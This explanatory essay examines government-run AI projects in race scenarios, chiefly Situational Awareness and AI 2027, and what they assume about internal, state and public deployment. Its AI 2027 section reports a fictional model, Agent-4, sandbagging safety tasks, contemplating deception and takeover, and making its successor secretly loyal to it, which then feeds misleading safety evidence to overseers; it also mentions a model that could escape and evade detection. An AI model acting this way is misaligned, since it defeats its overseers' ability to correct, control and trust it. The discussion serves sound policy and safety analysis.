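# Government-lab national projects in AI race scenarios, and what they assume about deployment

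## What is a government-lab national project, and what counts as deployment?

A government-lab national project is one in which a state owns, directs or is the controlling partner in developing the most capable AI, for security reasons. The companies that build such AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs, and the American ones are in private hands. The expectation that this will change comes mostly from race scenarios, which are accounts of a future where rivalry between states or companies drives decisions about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an American project of this kind in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the other well-known account, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain.

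Writers on the subject often compare these projects to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The comparison also brings to mind a single secret laboratory, but the arrangements that people propose or predict for AI vary widely in how much they hand to the state.

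### From contract to ownership

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats seizing a company as the extreme end of a continuum. Measures far short of seizure can give a government a say over who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release.

Ordinary procurement is the loosest arrangement. An agency buys access to a model on the company's terms, much as a bank would. The state controls its own spending and use, within the company's acceptable-use policy, but has no say in what the company builds next or sells to others. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complained that under this arrangement the American government rents closed systems it cannot fully control. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about Anthropic's usage limits. Anthropic had put its model Claude into classified systems but maintained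 its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected, according to The Cairo Review.

A defence contract with security conditions gives the state more control over the company. It can require security clearances for staff, guarded data centres and limits on who may see the work. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness compares the likely relationship to the one the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it develops and sells civilian jets freely. On this model, the state controls who works on the military product, how securely the company keeps it and who may buy it. The company's owners keep the company and its commercial business, unless the contract says otherwise.

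In a joint venture, the government becomes a partner in the work. Aschenbrenner imagined one between the large cloud providers, the labs and the government, with Congress approving trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies would continue to exist, but government representatives would have a say in what to train, which tasks get computing power and when a model may be released. How much influence they would have depends on terms that Aschenbrenner did not specify.

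In a forced merger of several labs, the state eliminates competitors by controlling who may build frontier AI and directing chips and researchers to its chosen organisation. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the president invokes the Defense Production Act (DPA) to shut down the projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A commenter quotes this example in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. The DPA is a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private production for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) noted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a government that monopolised the necessary computing power could get much the same result without nationalising any company, though it is disputed whether the Act could be used this way.

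State ownership gives the government the tightest control. The government owns the company or its assets, including the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The government also appoints the management and can decide everything a private board decides now. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for state ownership out of distrust of the "oligarchs" who run the labs, not to win a race.

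Shares alone do not put a government at this end of the range. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government orders as the beginnings of nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun: OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government 5 per cent of the company, and Washington has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* calls such stakes "soft" nationalisation, as distinct from the "hard" kind, and opposes both. But Kalash would have the state hold its shares passively, with capped or suspended voting rights. A government with 5 per cent on those terms could not use its shares to hold back a model even briefly, though a government with no shares might be able to do so through a strict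 defence contract.

Most race scenarios describe the middle of the range. Aschenbrenner thought literal nationalisation possible but expected "a more suave orchestration" through defence contracts, a joint venture and a merger that the labs would enter "voluntarily" (the inverted commas are his). In *AI 2027* the president receives a memo whose options run up to full nationalisation, holds off, and adds security requirements to an existing defence contract. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" by its aim of racing to advanced AI and establishing unilateral American control over AI development worldwide. Hastings-Woodhouse is the exception, and deliberately took the extreme case of a single project under direct government control.

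American policy in mid-2026 was looser than any of these. A June executive order offered labs a voluntary way to show the government new models before release, and it rejected a licensing system. The Cairo Review describes this policy as state access without formal state control.

### Why a race draws the state in

Race scenarios assume that AI will surpass good human experts. *AI 2027* defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Barnett and Scher set a slightly lower bar, that AI substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, but the difference hardly matters to a defence ministry. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less advanced and usually means AI that matches people across the board, but the term is used loosely. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, starts its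 definition of AGI with systems as good as humans. The definition ends, as quoted by MeriTalk, with systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Forecasters are no longer the only people who use the stronger term. Late in 2026, Meta's chief AI officer wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported.

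The supposed route from one level to the other is an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that follows when AI does the research that improves AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab does as much research on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. They estimate that in August 2027 the multiplier is 25 for the leading American lab and 10 for its Chinese rival. Each month, the American lab would then do 25 months' worth of research and the Chinese lab 10, so the gap would grow by 15 months of work at the pace of research without AI. A delay of a few weeks can then equal years of research at that pace.

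This calculation somewhat overstates the leader's advantage. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which by the scenario's account supply about half of AI progress, with more computing power supplying the rest. The scenario's forecast also includes diminishing returns and eventual hard limits, at which point a pursuer can catch up. Still, much of the case for haste depends on an intelligence explosion. Without one, a three-month lead is worth roughly three months, and a state could probably get what it needs through contracts.

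A government that does believe in an intelligence explosion has several reasons to move early, and the most concrete is the risk of theft. Anyone with access to the right servers can copy a frontier model's weights without the vast sums and expertise needed to train it. Aschenbrenner judged it probably impossible for a private company to withstand the full force of Chinese espionage alone. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND suggesting that, without government help, there may be no way to keep a determined state from stealing weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders can hardly check that, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that the labs could not stop a serious attempt.

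Military advantage is another reason given for government control. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that a lead of months could be decisive in a war, and that the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He thought it absurd to let a chief executive or a nonprofit board command a weapon that powerful. The Cairo Review reaches a similar conclusion from more ordinary military uses. Once armed forces depend on a model for cyber operations, targeting support or logistics, their government will demand assured access to it and the right to override the supplier.

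Fear of a rival's lead can reinforce itself even when neither side is ahead, as long as each believes the other might be. The more convincingly American labs describe their systems as dangerous in the wrong hands, the more reason Washington has to keep those systems from China, and the more reason Beijing has to regard the labs as part of an American security project. The Cairo Review warns that each government then pulls its own labs closer.

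### Four kinds of deployment

Deploying a model means using it for real tasks, whoever the user is. Many people in the industry use the word only for release to customers, and this narrower sense can hide a lot of internal use. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British learn nothing about the models it keeps in-house.

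This section distinguishes internal deployment (use inside the organisation that built the model), state deployment (use by government, armed forces or intelligence agencies), public release and diffusion.

In February the lab puts tens of thousands of copies of Heron to work inside the company. They write software, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. By April they do most of the programming and use more of the lab's chips than all the customers of its older models combined. This is internal deployment on a very large scale, with no product, price or announcement. Outsiders may notice only that the lab is moving faster.

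In May the lab installs Heron in a secure government data centre. An intelligence agency uses it to look for flaws in foreign networks and in its own, and the army tries it for supply planning. A few dozen officials have seen what it can do. By midsummer Heron has written millions of lines of code and been used in secret operations, but no member of the public has used it.

Public release comes in October, when ordinary customers can buy access. They may get Heron itself, or a smaller or more restricted version. If they use it through the company's servers, the weights stay where they were, and the company can refuse requests or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and nobody can recall it.

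Even then, little has changed in most workplaces. A hospital with a Heron account still books its operations as it did in September. Before that changes, it has to connect its records, settle who is liable for mistakes, train the staff and perhaps reorganise the work. Diffusion is the gradual spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households as they learn to use it, and some researchers hold that it takes decades however capable the model is. Unlike Heron's other stages, diffusion has no one in charge. A chief executive can order a release, and perhaps a president can too, but neither can order thousands of hospitals to learn to use the model.

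Heron's order of events is one of several. A government may buy a model that the public has had for a year. It may also make diffusion its main purpose. The Cairo Review, for example, reads China's "AI Plus" policy as pointing towards broad use in industry, services and administration rather than confinement in a weapons complex.

Something close to Heron's first half-year has already happened. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. In early June, according to reports that The Cairo Review cites, the US signals intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA), was using Mythos to help find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. The public got a separate version, Fable 5. Anthropic's selected partners are neither the state nor ordinary customers, so this kind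 of limited release belongs somewhere between state deployment and public release.

Some of the risk from an AI model begins well before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticizes many labs' safety policies for concentrating on tests before public release, an approach that suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer. Heron's weights were worth stealing in January. From February, its own developers could have misused it. It was also already working on its successor, which was a risk if it was misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its makers intended.

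The main texts appeared within ten months of one another. Aschenbrenner published the essay series in June 2024. It is 165 pages long, according to Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The US-China Commission's annual report, which recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", followed on 19 November 2024, and Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025.

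## What does Situational Awareness predict about the use of superintelligence?

In "The Project", Aschenbrenner mainly argues that the US government will take charge of superintelligence before the end of the decade. He discusses how the government, companies and the public would then use it mostly in asides and footnotes. His assumptions about deployment are spread across several chapters of the series, and some are in tension with each other.

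### The road to a state project

Aschenbrenner expects Washington to respond to AI as it did to Covid-19 in the spring of 2020, with a long period of inattention followed by a sudden and enormous effort. At the start of that March, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of GDP. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had seen the epidemic coming but had not foreseen the reaction.

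Situational Awareness predicts that alarm in Washington will grow out of AI's commercial success. By 2025 or 2026, AI earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, models can stand in for remote workers and start to automate software engineering widely. At some point, a model gives a frightening demonstration of its abilities, which might be helping a novice make a bioweapon or breaking into critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs could have a similar effect. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington becomes sombre, and officials begin to ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI.

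*Situational Awareness* predicts that the Project will be running by "late 26/27/28", with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site while a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built at record speed. It expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. Halfway through 2026, the signs were mixed. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that a government AGI project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). In June, Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" with AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

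Situational Awareness predicts that ordinary customers will already be using AI heavily when the state steps in, and that the money and fear generated by public release will help bring about the Project. The wait that Aschenbrenner later predicts for civilians therefore applies to superintelligence. He does not discuss what would happen to the labs' existing products after the labs merged.

Situational Awareness compares the labs' "voluntary" merger into the Project to the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The companies would keep such a large role that the paper describes the Project in a footnote as "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. The paper also suggests in a footnote that the Senate should confirm the Project's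 key officials, since Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project.

### Forecast or recommendation?

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but the chapter also makes many recommendations. It calls the Project the only sane option and says that starting earlier would be better. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, he says that American labs have a duty to work with the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Situational Awareness' *V. Parting Thoughts* makes "America must lead" one of three tenets of what he calls AGI realism, and describes the series as the single most likely scenario, with very large error bars.

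Readers differ on what Aschenbrenner wants. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach writes that he calls for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That goes beyond the text, which expects something short of literal nationalisation. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes his proposal as a voluntary consortium under government direction and doubts that it will happen even if the technology arrives.

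Situational Awareness makes a fairly safe prediction that superintelligence would alarm officials. Its claim that they would use it first for defence, then stabilise the world, then let companies sell it is closer to a plan. Aschenbrenner gives reasons why a sensible government might follow that order, but much less reason to think that an actual one would.

### Who gets to use it, and when

The first user is the organisation that builds the model. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, so automation can begin with their jobs without waiting for robots, biology laboratories or customers. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, predicts that automated researchers will make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

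A footnote in Situational Awareness estimates that a fleet equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia's A100 chips could produce about a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output matches the thinking of nearly 200 million people working around the clock. Aschenbrenner sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves about 100 million automated researchers. This is only a plausibility check, but it uses the entire fleet for internal deployment. Any chips that served customers or the military would have to be taken from research, at a time when he thinks a few months' lead could decide a war.

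Situational Awareness predicts that the state would first use superintelligence to develop defences against superhuman hacking, stealthy drones that could destroy the nuclear deterrent, engineered pathogens and rogue AI projects. Aschenbrenner also thinks the United States would have to reshape its armed forces completely "within a matter of years" or risk losing to an adversary that did so.

Most of the examples of military victory in Situational Awareness require a great deal of deployment. AI would compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade, and robot factories would use that technology to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Situational Awareness compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war.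 Aschenbrenner told Patel he was "pretty confident" that a country with superintelligence, two years and robots could gain a lead of that size. In the meantime, its data centres would be exposed, and a rival that saw this coming would have a strong incentive to strike them. He thought the threat of nuclear retaliation might be the only way to protect them.

Situational Awareness also describes a much faster route, though with noticeably less confidence. Merely possessing the first superintelligences, "even before being broadly deployed", might be enough to win, because they could shut down an older military by hacking it. The claim that a lead of months might be decisive depends heavily on this possibility. If hacking alone did not win, the leader would need factories, raw materials and trained units, and a lead of a few months could run out before they were ready.

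Aschenbrenner expects friction in the wider economy. Regulation might require lawyers and doctors to be human long after AI could do their jobs better, and society might resist the rapid spread of robot factories. He thinks robotics would cause a delay of a few years at most. But he suggests that competition between states could force governments to remove such barriers for military production. Weapons plants could then be using superintelligence while hospitals still waited for permission, even if no one had planned it that way.

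Situational Awareness predicts that private companies would turn to civilian applications of superintelligence "once the initial peril has passed", while the government would keep the military uses for itself. Aschenbrenner is encouraged by the precedents of nuclear power and Boeing's jets, which both grew out of military programmes. He does not say how long the initial peril would last, how to tell when it has passed, or which official could declare it over. If superintelligence arrives around 2030 and the armed forces take years to rebuild, the civilian market would probably open some way into the 2030s.

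A footnote in Situational Awareness also predicts that developers will keep open-sourcing models (publishing their weights) that lag "a couple years behind" the frontier, which would spread the benefits widely. This is hard to reconcile with the predicted timeline, in which AI can already do the work of AI researchers by 2028. Publishing a two-year-old model in 2030 would therefore give every rival with enough chips the means to start an intelligence explosion. To prevent that, the lag would have to grow or someone would have to stop the releases.

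Open models have so far stayed much closer to the frontier than that. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a set of grades posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June, put the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the best closed ones. It marked Aschenbrenner's expectation that open source would fade as "wrong", and concluded that locking up weights delays rivals without denying them the capability. A commenter objected that open models still trail too far to make a race less urgent. That objection is reasonable on Aschenbrenner's premises, since three months could be a very large gap during an intelligence explosion. Until one begins, though, a government that locked down the leading labs would delay other users by only a few months.

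For most other countries, access would depend on a political settlement. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join the development effort. A wider group, including countries that are not democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits in exchange for giving up their own superintelligence projects and accepting limits on how they deploy AI. America would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the deal might fix the ratio of the two sides' computing power. A government that planned to bargain with access would have a reason to hold back general release until it had a deal.

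### What the four arguments for state control imply

Aschenbrenner argues for state control on grounds of security, chain of command, safety and international stability. He uses all four to argue that the government must be involved in building superintelligence, but they have quite different consequences for who would get to use it.

The security argument restricts use of the model more than he acknowledges. He told Patel that to withstand a determined state, the computing cluster would need to be cut off from outside networks and run as something close to a military base, with vetted hardware and monitored staff. Such a cluster could not answer customers' requests over the internet. The lab could copy a model to commercial servers, but the weights would be easier to steal there. If followed strictly, the argument limits the best model to people with clearance to enter the site, or to places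 with equally strict protection.

The case for a proper chain of command is about who may order the use of a weapon. Situational Awareness argues that American government has courts, laws and generals who would refuse illegal orders, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". This argument bears directly on deployment by the state, but it gives no reason for the same officials to decide whether a bank or a university may use a model, unless every use of superintelligence counts as military.

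Situational Awareness treats safety mainly as a question of pace. Competing labs might all race through the intelligence explosion because any that stopped would fall behind, while a merged project could give up part of its lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner's example is a decision on whether to delay the next training run by three months because the tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. That decision is about development, but he also expects billions of superintelligent agents to be in charge of the economy and the armed forces soon afterwards, and somebody would have to decide when to trust them with that role. He rejects regulation as the way to make such judgements because he thinks it would be too slow.

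The argument from international stability depends most of all on deployment, and also on speed. The government would have to use superintelligence to protect critical infrastructure from new forms of hacking, to keep hostile states from building weapons with their own systems, and to shut down rogue AI. Little of this could happen at the secure site. To protect a power grid, for example, engineers or AI agents must work inside the utilities, on old equipment that the Project does not own. Aschenbrenner does not say how the Project would choose between keeping the model at the secure site for security and deploying it elsewhere for stability.

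### A slow government with an urgent job

Situational Awareness predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and gives the Manhattan Project as an example. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in a 1939 letter, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and got only $6,000. In 1941 a British report concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and the responsible American committee ignored it for months. The full effort began that December. A similar delay of about two years after a change of mood in 2027 would start the national AI project in 2029, when the intelligence explosion would already be under way.

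Situational Awareness predicts that shocks such as a bioweapon scare will make the US government take AI seriously. But a footnote points out that AI research may be easier to automate than biology, so the intelligence explosion could come before any such warning.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges this problem, writing that he is not confident a government project would be competent and that perhaps nobody is up to the task. Part of his answer is that start-ups improvising with superintelligence would be worse. He also wants the government to move a couple of years early, so that it can secure the labs, educate officials and get a merged lab working. He could fairly say that his Project relies on civil servants less than most, since the companies would supply the researchers and AI would soon do much of the work.

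The response to Covid is good evidence that Congress can spend trillions of dollars in weeks and that authorities can shut things down. It is weaker evidence that armed forces can absorb a new technology nearly as fast, because they have to change equipment, training and plans together. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), an evaluation carried out largely by Anthropic's model Claude, found that the government's response was behind Aschenbrenner's forecast as of March 2026, although his deadline for the Project had not passed. It also reported that companies were struggling to integrate AI agents into their work, which Aschenbrenner had predicted under the name "schlep". He gives little reason to think that a ministry of defence would have less trouble than companies.

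### Does the forecast help to bring itself about?

Six weeks after the series appeared, Deogin (2024) objected in *Against Aschenbrenner* that the series is "performative" and makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The argument draws on securitisation theory, from international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. Extraordinary measures then become acceptable. The number of deaths does not determine whether this happens. In Deogin's example, nobody would expect a country to bomb a neighbour's coal plant because its pollution kills ten people a year, but if a missile killed five, the country might seriously consider attacking the launch site.

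Deogin applies the work of Nathan Sears, who wrote his dissertation on why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity. According to its abstract, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the outcome depends chiefly on consensus or rivalry among the great powers. In the ten cases Sears examined, from the control of atomic energy to the ozone hole, efforts tended to fail when governments came to see the issue as a matter of national survival and did better when they saw a danger to everyone. Deogin counts 31 mentions of "national security" in the series and six of "humanity".

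If Deogin is right, the later and more generous stages of Aschenbrenner's rollout are less likely to happen. Aschenbrenner assumes that a country with a healthy lead would slow down for safety and then open the technology to civilians. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that security establishments are bad at noticing when they are ahead. American officials feared a "missile gap" during the Cold War, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. Officials who think this way might also take a very long time to agree that the initial danger had passed.

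Situational Awareness suggests that governments respond to events, regardless of what anyone writes. The physicist Leo Szilard warned early of an atomic bomb and was mocked until experimental results changed his colleagues' minds. The same seems true of AI, since a model that broke into a power grid would alarm Washington even if nobody had written essays about the risk. But Szilard also drafted Einstein's letter, which led to the first government committee on uranium, so writers can evidently hasten a state project and shape its purpose. How much Situational Awareness has done so is probably impossible to measure.

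Deogin's other complaint, that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a phrase, is only partly fair, because Situational Awareness does argue against an arms-control treaty for AI. Aschenbrenner explained to Patel that cutting arsenals from 60,000 nuclear warheads to 10,000 was stable because a country that cheated by building a few thousand more gained little. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a world with no nuclear weapons, in which the first country to cheat could win outright. Deogin counters that if AGI costs so much that only a frightened state would pay for it, states could decline to pay. That argument has held up less well, since the *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reports that by June 2026 investment in AI had exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections, although there was still no Project.

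### Could the state remain a customer?

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a less well-known reply from July 2024, addresses deployment more directly. It accepts that AGI is coming and that armies will need it, but denies that the state must therefore take over. Electricity is just as essential to military power, and the American government mostly buys it. The government keeps only the last few steps of production secret, such as the blueprints of the B-2 bomber. If AI is an input of this kind, the Pentagon can buy a general model and privately add its own data, tools and secret applications, while everyone else can go on using the same model.

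Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a stolen model is worth far more to a rival than stolen electricity. Someone who copies the weights of an automated researcher can use it to build better models straight away, without needing any secret military components. He would add that superintelligence belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons, whatever its civilian uses. The dispute depends on how much a model can do by itself. The more work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon, the stronger the case for the state as a customer. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI that slots into a job like a remote worker weakens that case, because whoever obtained such a system would have to adapt it far less.

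### What if superintelligence takes longer?

In an August 2024 article on the legal and security site Lawfare, *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) questioned the date of 2027 for AGI. Kannegieter wrote that language models could not reason, that good training data might run out, and that nobody had a cure for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Much of that technical case no longer holds. It relied on results such as a top score of 43 per cent on abstract puzzles where people averaged 84. Two years later, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reported that frontier models scored about 83 per cent on a benchmark of professional knowledge work and about 80 per cent on a hard test of software engineering. It graded the *Situational Awareness* forecast for knowledge work as on track.

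Kannegieter's policy argument does not depend on those scores. Leaders who think a contest for survival will end within three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising labs, excluding foreign researchers and banning some large models. With another decade, they could work on safety and on trust between governments, and they would no longer have an excuse for such desperate measures. Firms and public agencies would also have time to learn to use AI before anyone restricted access to it.

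Aschenbrenner concedes more of this than his tone suggests. He says that the last and hardest parts of a researcher's job might delay full automation by a couple of years, and that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. His case for the Project depends on AI developing quickly and on the United States having a close rival. He told Patel that if AGI had emerged in 2005, when no other power came near the United States, there would have been more room for the government to be less involved.

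## How does AI reach government, army and economy in AI 2027?

Unlike *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* puts dates on the rollout of AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, each time asking what would happen next, and nearly every new model comes with a decision about who may use it. At first OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, makes these decisions alone. By October 2027 it shares them with government officials on a joint committee, and the story splits into two endings depending on how the committee votes. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using a model that its researchers suspect of working against them. In the slowdown ending, it abandons that model and builds safer ones.

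Agents 1 to 4 belong to both endings. Agent-5 exists only in the race ending, and the "Safer" models only in the slowdown.

| Model | In use from | First users | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | OpenBrain's researchers | Early 2026, with a cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | OpenBrain's researchers | None |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | OpenBrain's researchers; close allies get limited access in August | July 2027, only as the smaller Agent-3-mini |
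| Agent-4 | September 2027 | OpenBrain's researchers | None |
| Agent-5 (race) | November 2027 | OpenBrain; senior officials and military leaders from December | Mid-2028 |
| Safer-3 (slowdown) | February 2028 | OpenBrain's researchers and chief executive; the president | None |
| Safer-4 (slowdown) | April 2028 | OpenBrain's researchers | May 2028, only as a smaller version |

### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

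OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for its own research in late 2025. It releases the model for sale to the public in early 2026, after several competing models, including one with published weights, have caught up with its previous product. In late 2026, as rivals begin to catch up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house. In January 2027 its safety team finds that an escaped copy might be able to hack into other servers, install itself there and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but AI 2027 puts the words "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks. The company would rather use Agent-2 for research, and because further training is still improving the model, it has little reason to stop and make a product. About 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 officials and the Chinese spies in the company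 know what Agent-2 can do.

Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Since the company does not plan to sell the model, its safety team worries less about misuse by customers and more about whether Agent-3 has developed the wrong goals. The White House is also content to keep Agent-2 and Agent-3 off the market, because this gives officials some time before people start losing their jobs.

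In July the trailing American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January. They also lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports OpenBrain. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and putting Agent-3-mini on sale. The smaller model is ten times cheaper to run than Agent-3 and still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Outside evaluators get it only a week before release. One of them retrains it on public biological data and finds it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a bioweapon. OpenBrain still sells the model because it reliably resists attempts to get around its safeguards when run on the company's servers, although that protection would be lost if the weights were stolen.

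OpenBrain makes each of these releases because its rivals have come close, and otherwise keeps its best model for research. If that is right, a national project that merged the rivals would remove the main commercial reason for selling advanced models. Public access would then depend on what officials wanted, as it largely does in the slowdown ending.

### How the contract tightens

In *AI 2027*, AI reaches the government through an ordinary-looking contract. In late 2026 the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though the department's bureaucracy slows integration. The contract uses "Other Transaction Authority", which is more flexible than normal procurement. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are not at all confident about this detail and chose it to be concrete. In the current web version, the department is scaling up such contracts at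 this point, whereas in the original it was beginning them.

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the American AI Safety Institute, partly out of self-interest, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop it. In a footnote, AI 2027 dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too uninformed, and too divided or deferential to the president. The Pentagon cares most about hacking, because thousands of copies of Agent-2 can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The president's advisers, who are technology executives, warn that nationalising OpenBrain would destroy what makes it valuable. The president instead adds security conditions to OpenBrain's contract, but they come too late to prevent China from stealing Agent-2. Military and intelligence staff then join OpenBrain's security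 team.

By May the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get them quickly. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their access, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. The requirement is meant to keep out spies, but it also removes some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous deployment. OpenBrain can spare them because AI now does so much of the work.

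Allied governments know much less. Britain's agreement with OpenBrain covers only externally deployed models, which excludes Agent-2 and the full Agent-3. The European Union is also behind, because OpenBrain has not released its best models there. In August the US government gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3, hoping for their goodwill in a future conflict. Agent-4 arrives in September, and when the press reports its existence in October, the allies are outraged to learn that they have been seeing obsolete models.

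Also in August, the White House becomes seriously alarmed. It orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead comes under threat. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, against 10 per cent for its Chinese rival. The Pentagon prepares plans to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort.

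### The vote on Agent-4

By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and relies on them for research and cybersecurity. The safety team then finds two signs of sabotage, neither conclusive. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety-related tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover while working on unrelated things.

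A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House amends the defence contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest.

The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 internally. The worried researchers say the whole project depends on a model that may be plotting against it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is weak and China is two months behind. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes adding safety training and monitoring the model more closely while research continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending.

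In this vote, government representatives help decide whether a private company's researchers may use the company's own model, Agent-4, which no customer has ever used. That is a much larger role than buying data analysis, as the government did a year earlier. *AI 2027* does not record who voted which way, so readers cannot tell whether the officials changed the outcome. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, points out in a summary that both the company's leaders and the senior defence officials stand to lose a lot of power by slowing down. Adding officials to the committee therefore does not necessarily make it more cautious.

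### The race ending: officials first, then factories

In AI 2027, Agent-4 helps design Agent-5 and secretly makes it loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain begins using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 produces a stream of persuasive prototypes and safety evidence for the Oversight Committee. In response, the committee gives Agent-5 more freedom to develop products, improve power plants, lobby the government, and help with weapons research and cyberattacks on China.

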